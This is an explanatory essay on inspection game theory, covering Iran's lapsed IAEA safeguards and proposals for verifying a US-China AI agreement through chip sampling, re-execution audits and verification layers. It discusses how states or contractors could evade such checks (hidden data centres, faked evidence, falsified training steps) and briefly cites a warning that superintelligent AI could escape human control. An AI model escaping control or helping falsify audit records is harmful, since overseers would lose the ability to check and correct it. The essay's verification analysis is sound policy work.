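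The basic game leaves out the option of refusing inspection, as North Korea did. A state that can turn inspectors away can commit a violation without risking detection. If refusing lowers its payoff by R, the state gains G − R from the violation, however good the inspectors' instruments are. With G = 4, R must be above 4 to deter this.

The current case is Iran, which had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). That is about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it, but they have not seen it since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged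 Bushehr power plant. By then, the IAEA had missed its goal of detecting a diversion within a month by well over a year.

Most of this is a failure of access, because the IAEA knew what to look for and had asked to see it. There is also a gap in detection. The day before the bombing, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never entered. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board also found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

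Enforcement has stalled as well. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but China and Russia voted against the referral and can veto any action the Council takes (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). The Council did impose sanctions after a similar referral in 2006. The penalty a country can expect for refusing inspectors therefore depends on relations between the great powers, which no inspection plan can change.

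Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. Iran, China and Russia demanded credible assurances against further attacks before inspections resume, in a joint statement reported by the Iranian state outlet Press TV in *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents access.

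The game shows why the attacks matter for deterrence, though it does not settle who is right. The loss L is measured against what a state gets if it complies, so if a government expects to be bombed whether or not it admits inspectors, the threat of bombing gives it no reason to admit them.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A state that complies with an arms-control agreement may still have other secrets to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model a state that could promise a rival not to arm. The rival needs enough monitoring to notice a secret build-up in time, but the same monitoring may show it where the state's forces and leaders are and how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would reveal a build-up in time and still leave the state secure. Where no such level exists, both sides go on arming, even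 though both would be better off with a deal they could trust.

Suppose that in the inspection game, every 0.1 of detection probability exposes secrets worth 0.5 to the inspectee. Reaching the threshold of 0.405 then exposes secrets worth about 2. The inspectee loses this much whether or not it complies, so its temptation to cheat under the treaty is unchanged. But if the treaty is otherwise worth only 1.5 to it, it will not sign, even if it does not intend to cheat. Inspections limited enough for it to accept would not deter a violation.

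Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors for years, which some governments wrongly took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Its leaders had reason to fear what the inspectors might learn, since American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and American and British forces bombed some of those services' sites in December 1998.

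Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Telling inspectors where the enriched uranium is could well help an attacker bomb it. A state moving the uranium to a secret plant would have every reason to make the same claim, so a refusal on security grounds is weak evidence for or against cheating.

Better procedures can ease the conflict. Under "managed access", a state may shield sensitive or commercially valuable information as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. At uranium enrichment plants, for example, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but under arrangements that protect the design of the machines. Such measures work best when the secret and the evidence of a violation are in different places, and are less useful when the secret is the location of the nuclear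 material.

### Who decides what is adequate

American officials have usually asked whether treaty verification would be "adequate" or "effective", knowing that it could not be perfect. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher argues that this is a political judgement, and that more technical work cannot resolve it. People who agree on what the instruments can detect may still disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat, how much harm a small violation would do, and what risks they would run without a treaty. A vague standard such as "adequate" can hold a coalition together during negotiations because each member can interpret it to fit their own view, but they disagree again when someone has to approve a specific number of inspections.

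These people assume different values of G and L in the game. Two officials can accept the same sampling tables but want different detection probabilities. One who thinks a state would lose five times what it could gain will accept 0.2, while one who thinks the gain and the loss are equal will want more than 0.5.

Technical facts still limit what anyone can reasonably call adequate. A test that finds a stolen bomb's worth of plutonium 9 per cent of the time deters only a state that would lose more than ten times as much if caught as it would gain if undetected. A government that relies on the test should be willing to defend the estimate that the state would lose that much.

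Even the amount of plutonium that counts as a bomb's worth depends partly on judgement. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut this "significant quantity" from 8 kg to 1 kg, because a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kg. In the store with 1,000 containers, a state would then have to empty only two, and inspectors aiming for a 95 per cent chance of detection would have to measure 777 containers instead of 259.

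## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every AI training run above a compute threshold. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. A training run is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations. The threshold would serve the same purpose as the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would ignore smaller runs and try to make sure that no larger one goes undeclared.

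### What the United States and China have agreed

There is no AI agreement to check compliance with. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. The next round of the dialogue was due in November. It was meant for sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

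Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without involving a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

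None of these commitments, as announced, includes verification. Before the November round, the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to discuss which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report one (*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). A government could secretly withhold a report, and without inspections the other side would have to rely on leaks and its intelligence services to find out. Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) treats what developers must do before releasing a system as a subject for later talks.

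Researchers have proposed much more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify the caps. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

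### Declared and undeclared use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared compute use is what the state says it is, and they have to rule out undeclared use in both known and hidden data centres. The IAEA has the same two tasks, and in Iraq it did well at checking declared activities but missed the undeclared ones.

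Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle provide assurance by itself, and together they would back each other up.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers whom one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
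| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for all the compute used | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
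| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Third parties find it hard to check |

If six independent layers each had a 0.3 probability of catching a violation, together they would catch it with probability 0.88. Real layers are less independent. For example, a project staffed by a few loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

As with nuclear material, a rational violator takes the route on which it is least likely to get caught. With G = 4 and L = 6 as before, suppose inspectors detect a secret run with probability 0.9 in a known data centre and 0.3 in a hidden one. A violation then loses the state 5 on average in the known data centre but gains it 1 in the hidden one. Raising the probability of detection in known data centres to 0.99 would not deter this state, because it would use the hidden one anyway. It would be deterred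 if inspectors found hidden data centres often enough, or if building and concealing one cost more than the expected gain of 1.

The main reason to think that hidden data centres are less of a problem than these figures imply is the scale they would need. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and it is hard to buy, house and power that many chips without anyone noticing. A state that makes its own chips can hide them more easily. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind. Inspectors who wanted a complete count of Chinese chips would eventually need access to Chinese chip factories.

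### Sampling chips

The best-known scheme for known data centres comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. It combines random inspections with re-execution, which means running part of a declared computation again on trusted machines to see whether the results match. It works like this:

1. Each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice only that copy could have produced.
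2. The inspectee keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a register of all the chips the inspectee owns. They check each one's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For every hash, the inspectee has to provide a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors re-execute parts of it to test whether it is genuine.
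5. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used, and inspectors compare this with the declaration.

The copies have to come at random moments because an inspectee that knew the schedule could put other weights in the memory just beforehand.

Suppose a state has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly trains a model with about 10²⁵ operations. The run takes about 115,000 chip-days, so finishing it within 30 days requires about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the stock. Each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one copy in that time. A chip drawn at random from the whole stock has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence, so inspectors who examine 63 chips a month have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Spreading the run over more months hardly helps the state, because it needs fewer chips but faces more rounds of inspection.

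The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to examine per year for the same 90 per cent chance, from Shavit's calculations.

| Size of the run, in operations | State with 100,000 chips | World stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | run not feasible | 58 |

The last column matters because several companies or states could each lend a small share of their chips to one secret run. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. For chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

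These numbers are guaranteed only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a copy saved before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that the run went on to cross it. The run might have stopped there. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the threshold at half the size that worries them.

Inspectors can therefore reach a high detection probability on known chips by sampling fairly few of them. Doubling the sample from 63 to 126 chips a month would raise the detection probability from 0.9 to 0.99. But this assumes that inspecting a chip used in the secret run always reveals the run. The inspectee might have a method of faking the evidence that has a one-in-twenty chance of working. If it worked, every sampled chip would pass, so the detection probability could not exceed 0.95 however many chips inspectors examined.

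### Re-execution in practice

Shavit listed three obstacles to repeating a training run. The inspected party would not want to reveal its data and weights, a full repeat would cost as much as the original, and the results would probably not match exactly.

There has been progress on the last two. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The company could skip some of the work and invent the records, so the system requires it to seal its records of every training step before anyone chooses which steps to check. The auditor then draws steps at random and recomputes from the last saved state before each one. The full design takes its random numbers from a public source, much like the verifiable device that von Stengel wanted for arms inspectors,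 although the prototype generates them locally.

The prototype detected a false report about the size of an update to a model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights). In targeted checks, it also detected skipped updates and false reports of the model's error. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got the same results down to the last bit. If honest repeats always match, inspectors can treat any mismatch as suspicious. They don't need an alarm limit that trades missed violations against false alarms, as they do when measuring plutonium. A rival state might still distrust the chips it has to use for the repeats. Xia and colleagues mention another 2026 system, Hawkeye, that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's chips on an ordinary processor.

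The deterrence threshold shows how much a small audit can deter. The table is for a hypothetical training job with 200 steps, of which the auditor checks ten, chosen with equal probability.

| False steps | Detection probability | Deters if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19 × G |
| 5 | 22.83% | 3.38 × G |
| 10 | 40.85% | 1.45 × G |

To have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten false steps, the auditor would need to check 41 steps. If only one step were false, it would need to check 180, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole job. This method therefore suits a compute threshold relatively well, since a state that wants to understate a run by a large amount has to falsify a lot of it. A ban on training with certain data would be much harder to enforce, because a few steps might be enough to break it.

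Xia and colleagues also tried directing checks towards steps with unusual records. When the company had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, this cut the auditor's time by 49 or 67 per cent compared with uniform sampling, depending on the setting. When the company had skipped updates, the records mostly looked normal, and the guided audit took 38 per cent longer in the case where none of the false steps stood out. The researchers used their knowledge of the violations to calculate how many checks were needed, but a real auditor wouldn't have that information. A company that knows what looks suspicious can also make its false steps look ordinary, so the auditor always has to choose some steps at random.

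ReplayAudit is far from ready to verify a treaty. Its auditor sees the model and the training data openly, which a rival state would not allow. The tests involved fine-tuning, a far smaller job than training a leading model on thousands of chips. The audit also covers only the job the company has recorded, so it cannot detect another model the company has trained elsewhere.

Most of the hardware is missing too. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed what still had to be developed, including suitable network taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and small computing clusters that both sides could guard. There were also no reliable tests for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution. Until there is substantial progress on these problems, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the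 technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### Where AI differs from plutonium

A government that expects a more capable AI system to give it a decisive lead over its rivals may value G very highly. If G is nine times L, inspectors have to detect violations with a probability above 0.9, so even the six hypothetical layers above would fall short. The penalty may also be small. The United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions, so the main penalty for either would be the other's response, such as resuming its own training. That response would matter less to a state already far ahead.

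The size of G depends on what a government believes about the technology. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests a large G. But Scher and colleagues warn that superintelligent AI could escape human control and kill everyone. A government that shared this fear would gain much less from a secret run, and might not want one even if the run were certain to go undetected.

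Detection may also come too late. Inspectors who find missing plutonium may still have weeks before it becomes a weapon. A finished model is usable immediately, and as Shavit notes, anyone who has the weights can copy them undetectably. The basic game assumes that a caught violator loses its gain. If it instead keeps a share r of the gain, compliance pays only when

P > G / [(1 − r) × G + L]

With G = 4 and L = 6, the required detection probability rises from 0.4 to 0.67 if the violator keeps everything (r = 1). In that case, no detection probability is high enough if G is at least as large as L.

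The obvious remedy is to catch the run before it finishes. Shavit suggests sampling continuously and looking for a fraction of the forbidden amount of compute. Smaller runs take more inspections to catch, roughly in inverse proportion to their size, so catching our run of 10²⁵ operations after a tenth of the work would take about 7,700 inspections a year instead of 771.

Improvements in algorithms have a similar effect. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If, for illustration, the compute required halved every year, then after three years a state could train the model that negotiators had worried about with an eighth of the original compute, and would not have to declare it. Lowering the threshold to match would require eight times as many inspections, or more than 1,800 inspectors in Shavit's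 worldwide example, and would bring many more harmless runs under the agreement. Eventually the threshold would fall below what a state can train on old or unregistered chips, and sampling more chips from the register would not help. Shavit answers that the most worrying runs may always be the largest ones of their time, which inspectors can find with few samples. That works if the agreement is meant to slow the leaders down, but not if it is meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability.

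Finally, the chips that train language models have many other lawful uses, such as running climate simulations. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it is training a neural network, and he accepted that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until there is one. A violator could use an exempt chip just as well as a hidden one. Inspectors could compare a data centre's power use with its declared work, but they would then have to check the climate simulations as well.

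### Monitoring that both sides can accept

Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. One reason is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, which is severe for AI. An inspector that can see exactly what a chip computes could steal the model, and the weights of a leading model may be worth more to a rival than anything it could learn from a visit to a nuclear plant. More sensitive instruments can also produce more findings that nobody can explain. In the test-ban game, a quota of inspections deterred less when there were more unidentified tremors, so a government with better seismographs might have asked for more visits.

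One reply is to make the checks confidential. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors receive hashes instead of weights. The inspected party can also remove the storage from a server and send the chips to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors never enter its data centres. Baker and colleagues want to use devices vetted by both sides to analyse the data and keep it secret. In the earlier example, the state that refused to sign would accept a treaty worth 1.5 if the value of the exposed secrets fell from about 2 to 1.

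The state has to believe that the checks are confidential, and its rival has to believe that they detect violations, but neither will simply trust equipment that the other has built. One proposed answer is joint testing, in which engineers from both countries would try to break the same devices, so each government could see for itself what the devices reveal and what they miss. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, likewise discuss how to develop verification methods that both countries trust. A drawback of joint tests is that engineers who learn how to break a device also learn how to cheat it. But the tests would replace guesses about P with measurements, and they could begin before the governments agree on any limit.
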